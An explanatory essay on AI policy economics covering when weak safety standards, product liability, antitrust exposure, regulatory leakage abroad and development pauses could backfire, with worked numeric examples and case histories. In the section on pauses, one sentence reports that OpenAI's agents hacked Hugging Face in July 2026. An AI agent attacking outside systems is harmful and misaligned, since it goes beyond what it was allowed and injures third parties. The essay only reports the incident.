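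Two differences between the models seem to explain this. First, in Laufer's model the specialist adds the same amount of safety whatever the developer has done, so without a rule, any cut by the developer makes the product less safe. In Tsoy's model, the developer's customers aim for a fixed level of safety and make up any shortfall themselves. A minimum below that level gives the developer no new assurance, because it could already count on them to fill the gap. Second, the customers in Tsoy's model negotiate the developer's fee after it has invested in safety, so a developer that leaves them more work can't charge them as much. In Laufer's model, the companies agree on the split beforehand.

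Whether a weak standard backfires therefore depends on facts that researchers could investigate, such as how customers respond when a developer does less testing and whether they then pay less for its model. Tsoy's result assumes identical customers and perfect enforcement, covers everyday errors but not catastrophic risks, and applies only while the companies stay in the market. Tsoy warns that a very strict minimum could drive the developer out. In both models, the market may give a developer too little reason to invest in safety because its customers receive part of the benefit.

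The order and terms of such deals can also matter for other policies. *The Economics of AI Supply Chain Regulation* (Qian, Mehra and Liu, 2025) examines product quality in a market where two competing companies pay to adapt a developer's AI model. Policies that push down the companies' prices can also reduce what they earn from better quality, so they invest less in it. Consumers gain from such policies only when computing or data preparation is expensive. The study measures benefits to consumers, not safety, so it supports the general mechanism but not Laufer's specific result.

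### Regulating uses or models

The bad case in Laufer's model resembles proposals to regulate the uses of AI and leave model developers alone. Perault (2025) defends this approach in *Regulate AI Use, Not AI Development*, written for the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, arguing that governments have long regulated what people do with technology, not how companies make it. For example, no single law governs how manufacturers build computers, but people who use computers to commit crimes are liable.

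Some rules about uses would not create the incentive the model describes. A minimum standard for hospital software assures the developer that another company will make the product safer. A law against fraud doesn't, because it only punishes the criminal who misuses a chatbot. The same distinction applies to bills in the US Congress. Democrats' bills tend to focus on misuse, such as deepfakes, while Republicans' bills more often focus on the technology itself, according to Reason's *Democrats and Republicans Both Want To Regulate AI* (2026). Deepfake bans leave the developer in much the same position as fraud laws do.

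Britain may be closer to the bad case. The essay *Burnham should regulate AI at the model level* says Britain regulates only the use of AI. Developers have promised to test their models before release and to manage risks, and the essay calls on the government to enforce those promises. It argues that regulating models as well could reduce the overall burden, because one regulator could deal with their design directly. That would help small companies in particular if it spared each of them from repeating the same tests.

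The European Union began with a similar plan. LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We’re Lucky* explains that the act originally covered only AI systems with a specific purpose, and that legislators added rules for models after ChatGPT's release in late 2022. Some products could still come close to the bad case once the postponed rules for high-risk uses apply. A company that builds a hiring tool on a model below the act's compute threshold will have to meet strict safety duties, while the model's developer will have lighter ones, mainly about documentation and transparency.

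There are good reasons to regulate uses of AI models. The company that adapts a model usually knows most about who will use it and what could go wrong. The AI researcher Andrew Ng compares models to electric motors, which go into many products. *How should AI be regulated?* recounts his argument that making motor manufacturers liable for every product would limit what people could build with motors. A model developer likewise cannot tell whether a request for information about poisons will come from a pharmacist or a murderer.

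The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor go further and argue that safety is not a property of a model. People can often get around a model's safeguards, and stricter safeguards can hinder legitimate users. City Journal's *New York’s RAISE Act Misses AI Safety Risks* uses their argument to oppose rules for frontier models, and adds that companies increasingly rely on filters, monitoring and human oversight outside the model.

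These arguments show that rules for models are not enough on their own. There is still a case for giving developers duties, since some flaws are cheaper to fix once in the model than separately in every product. Laufer's remedy also includes a rule for the specialist. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, recommend regulating large developers as organisations rather than regulating their models, which could cover safety work outside any particular model. LawAI's *Mapping AI Policy* (2026) divides the AI supply chain into seven stages, including platforms and end users, so governments could act in several places besides models and uses.

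American policy is now moving away from the kind of standard that backfires. *Regulating AI Well Requires Paying Down Our Regulatory Debt* (Ramzanali and Lenhart, 2026) describes proposals to require testing of advanced models before release and to have an industry body oversee their developers. Such rules may start out weak, but Laufer and colleagues find that a minimum safety standard for the developer alone does not backfire.

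Their model leaves out the effect a weak rule could have on later legislation. *How valuable are weak AI safety regulations* suggests that a weak rule might make stronger ones easier to pass, or might persuade people that the government has already done enough. The essay finds no clear evidence for either effect.

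## How liability changes who develops AI and on what terms

In Laufer's model, a weak standard can lead a developer to cut its safety work, partly because the developer owes nothing when its product hurts someone. Liability makes the developer pay for that harm, which gives it a reason to take even precautions that no regulator has thought of. But this incentive is weak for a developer that could not pay the damages, and the threat of lawsuits can drive useful suppliers out of a market or make companies reluctant to look for dangers.

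### Firms too small to pay

A firm cannot lose more than it owns. Lawyers call a defendant that can't pay its full debt to victims *judgment-proof*, and Shavell (1986), in *The Judgment Proof Problem*, worked out how this affects safety. The best level of care for society minimises

x + p(x) × H

where *x* is the cost of care, *p(x)* is the chance of an accident, which falls as care increases, and *H* is the harm. Under strict liability, a firm that cares only about its average profit, and whose assets *A* are smaller than *H*, minimises

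x + p(x) × A

Suppose a start-up worth $50 million runs an AI system that has a one-in-a-thousand chance each year of causing $10 billion of harm. The expected harm is $10 million a year, but the start-up can pay at most $50 million, so its expected liability is only $50,000 a year. It would turn down a precaution that cost $60,000 a year and removed the danger. A company worth more than $10 billion would pay up to $10 million a year for the same precaution.

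A negligence rule can work better than strict liability for a firm like this. The table shows the most each firm would pay for a precaution that halves the risk, if courts treat that precaution as reasonable care.

| Firm's assets | Expected payment without the precaution | Most it would pay under strict liability | Most it would pay under negligence |
|---|---|---|---|
| $50 million | $50,000 | $25,000 | $50,000 |
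| $1 billion | $1 million | $500,000 | $1 million |
| $10 billion | $10 million | $5 million | $5 million |

The precaution saves the firm half of its expected payment under strict liability, but all of it under negligence, because a careful firm then owes nothing. The last figure stops at $5 million because a sensible court would not demand a precaution that costs more than the harm it prevents. The advantage of negligence depends on courts knowing what reasonable care is, which is hard for a new technology.

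The start-up also has too little reason to stay out of the business. If the system earns $1 million a year, launching it is profitable for the start-up even though the expected harm is $10 million a year. The start-up won't choose to buy full insurance either, because a fair premium would also be $10 million a year, and 99.5 percent of that would cover losses the start-up would never bear itself.

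Liability can bankrupt large companies too. By the beginning of 2001, 600,000 people had sued over asbestos. The economist Michelle White reports that defendants and insurers had by then spent an estimated $54 billion and that 85 companies had filed for bankruptcy.

None of this by itself makes liability backfire. A $50,000 incentive is tiny compared with the danger, but without liability the start-up would have no legal incentive.

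### Hazardous work moving to small firms

Liability can backfire if it moves dangerous work from companies that can pay to companies that can't. Suppose large firms have one accident per thousand projects without liability, because they care about their reputations. With liability they have half as many, but they also hand some projects to small contractors, which have two per thousand. If a share *m* of the projects moves, the number of accidents per thousand is

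0.5 × (1 − m) + 2 × m

This exceeds the original rate of one when *m*, the share of the work that moves, is more than a third. Below that, the transfer offsets only part of the reduction in the rate.

There is good evidence that companies do transfer such work. In *Liability and Large-Scale, Long-term Hazards*, Ringleb and Wiggins (1990) studied small firms entering American industries between 1967 and 1980, focusing on workplace hazards that cause disease many years later, when a small employer may no longer exist. Changes in liability rules in the early 1970s gave large companies a reason to separate themselves from such work, and small corporations then entered risky sectors at substantially different rates. In *Organizational Responses To Legal Liability*, Barney, Edwards and Ringleb also found that companies exposed to these claims did less of their production in-house and that small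 firms' production grew.

In a well-known case from 1973, Allied Chemical gave production of the pesticide Kepone to Life Sciences Products, a small company owned by two former Allied employees. Kepone dust covered the plant's floor, and emissions sometimes stopped nearby traffic. *Accidents Waiting to Happen* (Alberini and Austin, 1999) reports that the government fined Life Sciences $3.8 million, but the company was worth $32 by then and never paid. The arrangement did not fully protect Allied, which was fined $13.2 million in 1976 for polluting the James River.

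Alberini and Austin also tested whether strict liability made chemical spills less serious. They used federal records of spills from 1987 to 1995, when the number of states with strict liability for cleaning up hazardous sites rose from 27 to 40. They found that strict liability reduced the severity of spills, once they allowed for the fact that states with worse spills were more likely to adopt it. Simple comparisons that ignored this made the policy look useless or harmful. They also found signs that firms were moving risky processes to smaller companies. Another version of *Accidents Waiting to Happen* adds that small firms may have specialised in riskier production without necessarily becoming more numerous. In this case, the transfer only partly offset the safety gains from liability.

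Liability can also favour large firms. A study summarised by the US Small Business Administration lists reasons why it might help either small or large firms. Small firms have fewer assets to lose and less reputation to protect, but they pay more per product for precautions and lawyers, and they depend more on commercial insurance. Which firms benefit probably depends on the size of the harm. A start-up worth $50 million has to pay a $5 million claim in full and may have no legal department to fight it, so frequent claims of that size favour its larger rivals. A $10 billion claim costs the start-up no more than $50 million, so the risk of very rare disasters gives it an advantage over a larger company with more to lose.

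### Suppliers that leave the market

When the maker of a faulty product goes bankrupt, victims look for someone else who can pay. In the 1980s Vitek was the leading American maker of jaw implants, each of which contained about five cents' worth of a polymer from the chemical company DuPont. The implants began to break apart, and Vitek filed for bankruptcy in 1990. Patients and their spouses then brought 651 lawsuits against DuPont. DuPont, which had earned a few thousand dollars from the implants, won every case that went to trial, but this took ten years and cost more than $40 million.

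DuPont stopped selling materials for any permanent implant, and other large suppliers did the same. About 60 percent of surveyed suppliers were unwilling to serve implant makers, mainly because they feared lawsuits. Galasso and Luo (2019), in *When does product liability risk chill innovation*, measured the consequences by comparing American patents for implants with patents for other medical devices from 1985 to 1995. They left out jaw and breast implants, the subject of most of the lawsuits. After 1990, patents for the remaining implants fell by 36 percent relative to patents for other devices.

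Implant patents by American firms also fell relative to those by foreign firms, which could more easily buy materials elsewhere. This suggests that the loss of suppliers caused the decline, since patients' fear of implants would have hurt both groups. DuPont and other polymer makers did not patent less. Galasso and Luo put the cost of the missing devices at $4.1 billion a year or more, though they did not estimate how many injuries the suppliers' caution prevented. In 1998 Congress exempted suppliers of materials from liability if they took no part in designing or making the implants, and patenting gradually recovered four to five years later.

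Galasso and Luo suggest that AI and robotics could have the same problem, because a few large companies supply many small ones and the harms are hard to predict. In their model, a supplier facing liability first raises its price, then leaves the market when the expected liability exceeds what any customer would pay. Suppose a medical start-up would pay at most $100,000 a year to use an AI model. If the model's developer sees a one-in-ten-thousand chance of a $2 billion judgment each year, its expected cost is $200,000, and it will refuse to sell to the start-up. It might still sell to an established hospital supplier that could promise to cover its losses. After the Vitek affair, many suppliers that stayed in the market demanded such promises, along with proof of insurance and assets, which small implant makers would have found harder to provide.

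Polymer makers earned only about 0.005 percent as much from implants as from their other customers. Healthcare could be a large market for AI developers, so they have more reason to stay and make their products safer. The exemption Congress gave suppliers also suits AI less well. DuPont sold a general-purpose material and knew little about jaw surgery, whereas an AI developer can fix flaws in its model before customers build on it. Exempting the developer would remove one of its reasons to fix them.

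Childhood vaccines are another precedent. In the 1970s and 1980s, American parents sued the makers of a vaccine against diphtheria, tetanus and whooping cough, known as DTP, because they believed it caused brain damage. According to testimony submitted to the North Dakota Legislative Assembly (2023), the number of suits rose from one in 1978 to 73 in 1984. Vaxopedia's *About Those Lawsuits That Almost Put Vaccine Manufacturers out of Business* (2019) quotes an estimate that plaintiffs claimed $1.3 billion in 1984, more than 20 times that year's DTP sales. Plaintiffs never received most of the money they claimed, but manufacturers could not know in advance how much they would have to pay.

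Several manufacturers left the market until only one remained. The US health department's *Why is there a National Vaccine Injury Compensation Program* dates this to 1984, while North Dakota State University's *The National Vaccine Injury Compensation Program (NVICP) and Vaccine Manufacturer Liability* (2025) dates it to the end of 1985. Doctors faced shortages, and one maker's price reached $11.40 a dose in 1986, compared with a market price of about $2.80 two years earlier. Scientists later found that the vaccine could cause fever-related seizures but not lasting brain damage. Much of the liability therefore gave manufacturers no useful information about how to make the vaccine safer.

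In 1986 Congress created a compensation programme that pays injured people without requiring proof of fault, funded by a tax on each dose. The manufacturer Lederle cut its list price to $5.41 and credited the programme and the decline in lawsuits, according to the trade publication Pink Sheet. Even with a tax of $4.56, the vaccine cost 13 percent less than in 1986. *Dispelling Vaccine Legal Myths* points out that manufacturers kept some liability. From 2006 to 2023, the programme compensated just over 10,000 claims for more than 5 billion doses. The damage to supply is well documented, but these sources do not estimate how many more children fell ill because of the shortages, so they do not establish whether liability backfired as a safety policy.

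Withdrawing a product can also be the right response to liability if the product does more harm than good, but legal defence costs can drive useful products off the market too. The economist W. Kip Viscusi describes a contraceptive device with annual sales of $11 million. Its maker spent $1.5 million in one year successfully defending itself against four lawsuits, then discontinued the device.

### More research at moderate levels of liability

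Liability also rewards companies for inventing safer products. *Product Liability, Research and Development, and Innovation* (Viscusi and Moore, 1993) compared large American manufacturers in the 1980s that faced different liability costs. At the average cost, liability raised research spending relative to firm size by 15 percent. It increased this spending at low and moderate costs but reduced it at very high ones. The effect was stronger for research on products than on manufacturing processes, as one would expect if companies were trying to avoid claims over defective designs.

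The study compared different firms rather than following a change in the law, so companies with high liability costs may have done more research for other reasons. But Galasso and Luo's own 2017 study also suggests that liability can encourage research. When American states reduced doctors' liability for malpractice, patenting of medical devices fell, probably because doctors had less reason to buy devices that prevent injuries.

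Lawsuits may affect product launches more than invention. In *Product Liability Litigation and Innovation*, Galasso and Luo combined records of lawsuits and new products at leading medical device firms. Sued firms and their competitors in the same product categories introduced fewer new products, but their patenting did not slow and other categories were unaffected. The implant and vaccine cases are therefore a reason to worry about extreme liability for AI, especially for suppliers that earn little from a risky use, but they are poor evidence that moderate liability would hold back AI research.

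### Reasons not to look for dangers

Liability can give a company a financial reason to avoid learning about dangers in its products, because its own tests can become evidence against it. If managers knew about a danger and did nothing, a jury may find them negligent or add punitive damages, which are meant to punish the defendant, to the victim's compensation.

Suppose an AI product has a 10 percent chance of containing a flaw that would cause $50 million of harm. A test that reliably detects the flaw costs $1 million, and repairing it costs $30 million. If the flaw is present and the company doesn't test for it, the company expects to pay only $20 million, because victims will struggle to prove what went wrong. If the company finds the flaw and doesn't repair it, it expects to pay $60 million.

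| Choice | Company's expected cost | Expected cost to company and victims together |
|---|---|---|
| Don't test | 10% × $20 million = $2 million | 10% × $50 million = $5 million |
| Test, and repair any flaw | $1 million + 10% × $30 million = $4 million | $4 million |

Society gains $1 million from the test, but the company loses $2 million. Under strict liability, the company would have to pay for all the harm whether or not it had known of the flaw. It would then expect to pay $5 million without testing, so it would choose to test. Strict liability can reduce the advantage of not knowing about flaws, as can a legal duty to test. Even under strict liability, though, a company may avoid keeping records that help victims prove their case.

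Plaintiffs can use such records against a developer. In August 2025 the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who had died by suicide, sued OpenAI over his conversations with ChatGPT. Their complaint relies partly on OpenAI's own monitoring, which they allege flagged 377 of his messages for self-harm. OpenAI denies responsibility for his death. A company worried about such claims could respond better to warnings, as the law intends, or it could monitor less. The second response is plausible but undocumented, since nobody has measured how often AI developers avoid tests or records for legal reasons. Liability would backfire in this way only if it stopped testing that developers would otherwise have done and acted on.

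### Liability law for AI

In 2022 the European Commission proposed an AI Liability Directive to deal with missing evidence. It would have let courts order companies to disclose information about high-risk AI systems and, in some cases, presume that a company's fault had caused the system's harmful output. In February 2025 the Commission said it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement, and it did so that October.

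The EU's revised Product Liability Directive treats software, including AI, as a product and applies to products that companies put on the market after 9 December 2026. People who suffer injury, damage to property or loss of personal data can claim compensation for a defective product without proving negligence. If a company refuses to disclose evidence that a court has ordered it to produce, the court presumes that the product was defective. This makes it riskier to hide records, but disclosure can't provide results from tests that nobody ran. Companies can still defend themselves by showing that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time, unless a member state has removed that defence.

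Under the directive, the maker of a defective component can be liable along with the company that built it into a product, so an AI developer could have to pay for a flaw in its model. A small software supplier can ask its business customer to waive the right to recover compensation from the supplier. This helps small suppliers compete and leaves victims' own rights intact. Free software developed outside any business is exempt. The directive does not solve the judgment-proof problem because it does not require companies to carry insurance, but it lets member states set up compensation schemes for victims of insolvent companies.

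American proposals differ much more from one another. In 2025 Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced a bill that would treat AI systems as products and let people sue developers over defective designs or inadequate warnings. A Rhode Island bill went further, proposing strict liability for some injuries that advanced models cause to people who were not using them. Senator Cynthia Lummis proposed a *safe harbour* that would protect developers from lawsuits when professionals such as doctors use their systems, provided the developers publish specified technical information.

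A safe harbour reduces uncertainty, which could keep suppliers in the market, but it can also remove the incentive to do more than it requires. Suppose a large developer could spend $3 million to prevent $5 million of expected harm. If it is liable for that harm, it has a reason to spend the money. If publishing a $200,000 report protects it from all claims, it saves $2.8 million by publishing the report and skipping the precaution.

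Courts have begun to apply existing law without waiting for these bills. In 2024 Megan Garcia sued Character.AI, a chatbot company, after her 14-year-old son died by suicide. She also sued Google, which had hired the start-up's founders and licensed its technology. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida allowed product liability claims against both companies to proceed, including a claim that Google had supplied a component. Like the patients who sued DuPont, Garcia could seek payment from a much larger company if the start-up couldn't pay. The parties agreed to settle in January 2026, so the case did not establish how far a supplier's liability extends.

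Character.AI stopped offering open-ended chats to users under 18 in November 2025, while it faced lawsuits and pressure from regulators. Liability should arguably cause this kind of withdrawal from part of the market if the company could not make the chats safe.

### The case for designing liability better

The law professor Gabriel Weil accepts that ordinary liability handles catastrophic risks badly and argues for changing it. In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024), Weil points out that a regulator must decide which precautions developers should take, while strict liability leaves that decision to the developers, who usually know more than the regulator. Lawmakers also need less foresight, because a developer pays for the harm even if no rule covered its cause.

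Weil would allow punitive damages after smaller accidents that revealed a risk of catastrophe, because no company could pay for the catastrophe itself. Suppose a dangerous design causes 100 accidents of $1 million each for every $10 billion disaster. Adding $100 million to each smaller judgment would charge the developer for the full risk in advance. But the US Supreme Court has said that punitive damages more than nine times the compensation will rarely be constitutional, and these would be 100 times as large. Some disasters may also happen without any smaller accidents beforehand.

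Such a judgment would bankrupt the $50 million start-up, so Weil also recommends compulsory insurance. The start-up would then pay for its risk every year, but the fair premium of $10 million would equal a fifth of its assets. Like the fixed costs of safety rules, this could keep small companies out. But a premium depends on the danger, so a company with a harmless product would pay little. Excluding a start-up that cannot afford to cover its expected harm may be the policy's purpose.

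Shavell showed that compulsory insurance improves safety only if insurers can observe how careful a company is, because careful firms then pay lower premiums. If insurers can't observe this, a fully insured firm has no financial reason to take care and may become more dangerous than it was without insurance, when it at least risked losing its own assets. Requiring firms to hold a minimum level of assets avoids this problem, but *Minimum Asset Requirements and Compulsory Liability Insurance* (Shavell, 2005) notes that it can shut out firms that should be allowed to operate. In the example, a requirement to hold $10 billion would exclude a start-up that could afford the $10 million premium.

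Insurers have little experience of catastrophic AI accidents, and in late 2025 several large American insurers sought permission to exclude AI from some business policies. Nuclear power provides a possible model. American reactor operators each buy about $500 million of private insurance, and if an accident costs more, they all contribute to a common fund, which brings the total to roughly $16 billion. A pool of that size would cover the disaster in the example without requiring any one company to own $10 billion. Shavell's 1986 article also considers direct safety regulation, which works even when a company has no money but requires knowledge that regulators may lack.

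### An antitrust suit over slowing down

Companies can also face legal risk for working together to make AI safer. On 18 September 2026, four paying chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Elon Musk's SpaceXAI in a federal court in California. They claim that the companies illegally agreed to slow AI development, making subscriptions less valuable (Huamani, 2026, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*, Associated Press). They want to represent paying subscribers nationwide.

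The lawsuit focuses on 12 September, when Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay calling for the industry to slow down together. Altman, Musk and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind publicly supported the call the same day. To win, the plaintiffs will have to prove that the companies made an agreement, since rivals can express similar opinions without one. US antitrust law triples damages, so if 10 million subscribers each proved a loss of $20, the companies would owe $600 million.

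The plaintiffs don't object to a company slowing down on its own, but their complaint cites a July 2026 statement in which senior employees of several leading AI companies described "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" development. If those employees are right, competition most strongly discourages the option that the plaintiffs consider legal.

Antitrust law exists to protect competition, but it can also reduce cooperation on safety, which partly offsets the safety policy of a government that relies on companies to cooperate voluntarily. Some evidence suggests that legal risk was already affecting the companies' plans. In the essay, Amodei asked the US government for "a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations", according to the Los Angeles Times' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026). Altman replied that OpenAI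 welcomed consistent federal safety requirements but did not need to wait for legislation or an antitrust exemption to begin work.

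## How rules or pauses in one country shift development to others

A developer that slows down alone may see its rivals overtake it, and governments have a similar fear about safety rules. If one country makes AI development harder, companies may do the same work elsewhere. Economists call this *leakage*, a term from climate policy, where a carbon tax in one country can push steelmaking into another. They measure it as

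leakage = activity gained abroad ÷ activity lost at home

If a rule stops 100 projects at home and 40 of them reappear abroad, leakage is 40 percent.

Even full leakage does not make a safety rule backfire by itself. Suppose a country has 1,000 AI projects, each with a 1 percent chance of causing a serious accident in a year, so it expects ten accidents. A new rule drives 100 of the projects abroad. If foreign developers are just as careful, those projects still cause one accident a year on average, but in a different place. The move adds to the world's risk only if

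leakage × accident rate abroad > accident rate at home

The rule should also make the remaining 900 projects safer. The table assumes that it lowers their accident rate from 1 to 0.7 percent.

| Leakage | Accident rate abroad | Accidents at home | Accidents abroad | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No rule | – | 10.0 | 0 | 10.0 |
| 100% | 1% | 6.3 | 1.0 | 7.3 |
| 100% | 3% | 6.3 | 3.0 | 9.3 |
| 100% | 5% | 6.3 | 5.0 | 11.3 |
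| 40% | 5% | 6.3 | 2.0 | 8.3 |

When all the affected projects move abroad, the rule backfires only if the accident rate there is above 3.7 percent. When 40 percent move, the rate would have to be above 9 percent. A government that also wants AI jobs will regret losing the projects in every case, but that loss is secondary for a safety policy.

### Products withheld from Europe

A company that dislikes a country's rules can move its researchers, build its data centres elsewhere or stop selling a product there. Withholding a product doesn't move any development, although people often describe all three responses as AI leaving the country. European law encourages this response most, because the EU AI Act covers any model that a company offers in the EU, wherever the company trained it. A company can therefore avoid the Act's rules for a model by keeping it off the European market, but not by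 moving a laboratory from Paris to Texas.

Several large companies have delayed AI products in the EU or kept them out.

| Product | What happened in the EU | Reason given |
|---|---|---|
| Google's chatbot Bard | Missed a launch in 180 countries in May 2023 and arrived in July | Ireland's privacy regulator wanted more information |
| Apple Intelligence on iPhones | Arrived in spring 2025, about five months after the US launch | Apple cited uncertainty about the Digital Markets Act |
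| Meta's AI assistant | Meta paused the launch in June 2024 and went ahead in March 2025 | Ireland's privacy regulator asked Meta to delay training on users' posts |
| Meta's Llama models that can interpret images | From September 2024, the licence excluded developers based in the EU | Meta called European regulation unpredictable |

None of these companies was responding to the AI Act's safety duties for general-purpose models, which took effect only in August 2025. The Digital Markets Act is a competition law, and the disputes with the Irish regulator were about privacy. Companies also choose which reasons to make public. Apple was challenging parts of the Digital Markets Act in court, so it had an interest in showing that the law harmed consumers.

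Meta's licence could shift some AI development to other countries. It barred developers based in the EU from using the company's models but let Europeans use products that other companies had built with them. A start-up in Berlin that needed the models therefore had a reason to move its headquarters out of the EU, even if it sold only to Germans.

Small firms say that late products hold them back. In a survey for The App Association, a lobby group that reportedly gets much of its money from Apple, six in ten small technology firms in the EU and Britain reported late access to the most advanced models. More than a third of developers reported removing or weakening features to comply with rules. One European member complained about Apple Intelligence and iPhone Mirroring, both of which Apple had withheld. These answers are evidence of a nuisance, but some products may have arrived late for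 reasons other than regulation. The report also quotes a member who expects more start-ups to leave Europe, but it doesn't count any that have left.

### Companies, researchers and data centres that move

Documented threats to leave are more common than documented departures. In May 2023 Sam Altman said OpenAI might leave the EU if it could not comply with the AI Act, which Abiri cites as an example of companies resisting regulation. Within days Altman said OpenAI had no plans to leave, and the company later opened offices in Dublin, Paris and Munich. In 2024 OpenAI warned that California's SB 1047 could drive engineers and entrepreneurs out of the state. The bill's sponsor, Scott Wiener, replied that it would apply to any company doing business in California, so a company could not avoid it by moving its headquarters.

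Mario Draghi's 2024 report on European competitiveness counted 147 start-ups founded in Europe between 2008 and 2021 that came to be worth more than $1 billion, 40 of which had moved their headquarters abroad, mostly to the United States. Draghi blames inconsistent and restrictive regulation, but also a shortage of capital. The EU raised 5 percent of the world's venture capital, compared with 52 percent for the United States. The companies came from many industries, and most of the period was over before the European Commission proposed the AI Act. A company that moves its headquarters may also keep its engineers in Europe.

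Research on environmental rules gives some reason to expect that AI rules would push a modest amount of development abroad. Abiri cites a 2017 review by Dechezleprêtre and Sato, which concluded that environmental rules generally have small effects on competitiveness and can encourage cleaner technology. But software companies aren't tied to heavy plant such as steelworks, so they might move more readily than the manufacturers in those studies.

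A closer precedent for research is the American restriction on stem-cell funding. In August 2001 President George W. Bush limited federal money for research on human embryonic stem cells to cell lines that already existed. Scientists could still create and study new lines with private or state money. In *Growing Stem Cells*, Furman, Murray and Stern (2012) applied difference-in-differences to publications and their citations, and estimated that American output fell 35 to 40 percent below the expected level. ITIF (2012) used this result to argue against cuts in federal research funding.

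Most of the shortfall came in the first two years. Furman and colleagues found that scientists at elite American institutions, and Americans working with foreign partners, led the recovery after 2003. A partner abroad could presumably do work that the American laboratory could not charge to a federal grant, so some research probably moved abroad through collaboration without anyone emigrating. But the 35 to 40 percent measures only the activity lost at home, which is the denominator in the leakage formula, and some of the missing experiments may not have taken place anywhere.

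AI developers rely mainly on private money, so a government cannot restrain them just by withholding grants. If the stem-cell pattern held for AI, the richest laboratories would adapt first by working through foreign branches and partners, while smaller ones would do less.

Companies build data centres abroad when a rule at home applies to the buildings. Singapore stopped approving new ones in 2019 because they used so much land and electricity, and it began allowing a limited number again in 2022. In the meantime, operators turned to Johor, across the strait in Malaysia, where Chinese companies later rented chips to avoid American export controls. A safety rule that applies to a model wherever it is trained gives operators no such reason to move, though cheap power and quick building permits would still attract them.

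### When companies adopt the strictest rules everywhere

Strict rules can also spread abroad. The legal scholar Anu Bradford named this the *Brussels effect*, after the city where the EU makes many of its laws. If a market is too big to abandon, a company may apply that market's rules to all its customers because a single version is cheaper. It will do so when

cost of keeping a separate version > extra profit from a laxer version elsewhere

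Suppose a company could save $5 million by skipping a safety test that only the EU requires, but would have to spend $140 million to train a separate model for Europe. The company would test the one model it has, so the EU rule would make AI safer in other regions too, the opposite of what critics of regulation fear. But switching off a feature for European users costs almost nothing, so a rule about features may have no effect elsewhere.

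In 2018 Microsoft extended the GDPR's main rights to its customers worldwide, while Facebook moved the contracts of about 1.5 billion users outside Europe from its Irish company to its American one so that the law would not cover them.

AI companies have also responded to European rules in mixed ways. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft signed the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models, which includes commitments to assess the most serious risks. Each sells largely the same models in Europe and America, so a company that finds and fixes a flaw for European regulators will probably fix it for Americans too. Meta refused to sign, and its Llama licence and Apple's delayed features show that a company can easily treat Europe separately.

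Companies can also file one safety document to comply with a law and work from a different one. The legal document could then spread to every market without affecting how anyone trains a model. Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) points out in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Anthropic wrote one safety framework to comply with California's SB 53 and kept another as its own policy.

### The case that pauses backfire

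A pause is a much stronger measure than a testing requirement because it stops some development altogether. In *AI pause will likely backfire* (2023), Nora Belrose argues that a realistic pause would leave out some important countries, since each could gain economic and military advantages by refusing to join. Governments outside the pause would invest more to get ahead. The researchers least worried about safety would join laboratories in those countries, perhaps without leaving home, and illegal laboratories would rent computing power abroad. In terms of the earlier formula, Belrose expects high leakage and a higher accident rate where the work moves.

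Belrose also expects a pause to hurt safety research. Researchers learn how to control AI by testing their ideas on it, and a pause in 2023 would have limited them to models no more capable than GPT-4. Belrose argues that before capable language models existed, the field produced mostly theory that turned out to be of little use.

Later events support part of this argument. In July 2026 OpenAI's agents hacked the software platform Hugging Face, according to WYSO's *Anthropic and OpenAI CEOs call for AI development to slow down* (2026). GPT-4 could not have carried out such an attack, so researchers could hardly have studied that behaviour in it. But the attack also casts doubt on Belrose's claim, in the same essay, that safety research was keeping up with AI's abilities. If a pause began after such models were built, researchers could still study them.

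Belrose's remaining argument concerns hardware. If a pause stops developers from training better models but chipmakers keep improving their chips, developers will have much more computing power available when it ends. The essay assumes that the computing power a dollar can buy doubles every 2.5 years, so

improvement = 2^(years of pause ÷ 2.5)

After ten years, that gives a factor of 16. When the pause ended, developers could train far more powerful models almost immediately, leaving safety researchers little time to learn from the steps in between. People in the field call this unused potential a *hardware overhang*. Lifting the pause gradually would reduce the jump, but Belrose doubts that governments would manage it carefully.

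The number of chips matters as well as their price. If sales of AI computing power kept growing at their recent rate, they would be about six times as large after a two-year pause. Better hardware alone, improving at Belrose's rate, would give only a 1.7-fold increase over those two years.

That growth depends on AI developers' orders, though, and a long pause would give them less reason to buy. This reply comes from *Are There Examples of Overhang for Other Technologies?*, an essay by AI Impacts, a research group that studies the history of technology for clues about AI. The essay also argues that investors and skilled staff would leave during a ban, that the staff would take longer to win back, and that governments seldom lift a ban completely. In 1974, for example, American scientists suspended some experiments that combined DNA from different organisms, and when they resumed, they had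 to follow strict new guidelines.

AI Impacts looked through several hundred graphs of technological progress for cases where an outside event paused progress, which then quickly returned to its old trend. The closest match was the land speed record. The Second World War stopped progress in 1939, while engineers went on to develop jet engines for aircraft. Cars with jet engines broke the record repeatedly from 1963, but the record did not quite return to its earlier trend, and the rapid progress lasted only about two years.

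The search makes a dramatic jump look less likely, but this evidence is weaker than the number of graphs suggests. Few technologies have ever stopped for an outside reason while their main input kept improving, so there were few chances to observe an overhang. The outcome would also depend on what the pause covered. If it stopped only the largest training runs, researchers would keep finding better methods, and developers could combine these with the new chips once the pause ended.

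### Anthropic's six-week delay

On 30 November 2026 Anthropic announced a small pause, having postponed pretraining (the long first stage of training) for its next model from November to January. Amodei said the company would use at least six weeks to improve security and *alignment* (how well a model's behaviour matches human intentions), and would wait longer if progress was unsatisfactory. WSOC-TV's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* reports Amodei's view that six weeks is substantial, since the gap between leading American developers seldom exceeds a few months and Chinese models usually trail them by six to 12 months at most.

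The AI Futures Project, a research group that forecasts AI development, used its model of AI progress to estimate the effect of a six-week delay. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, reports that the delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days, about 6 percent of the delay's length, though the group thinks this estimate is slightly too low. The postponement is so short because Anthropic's other research continues.

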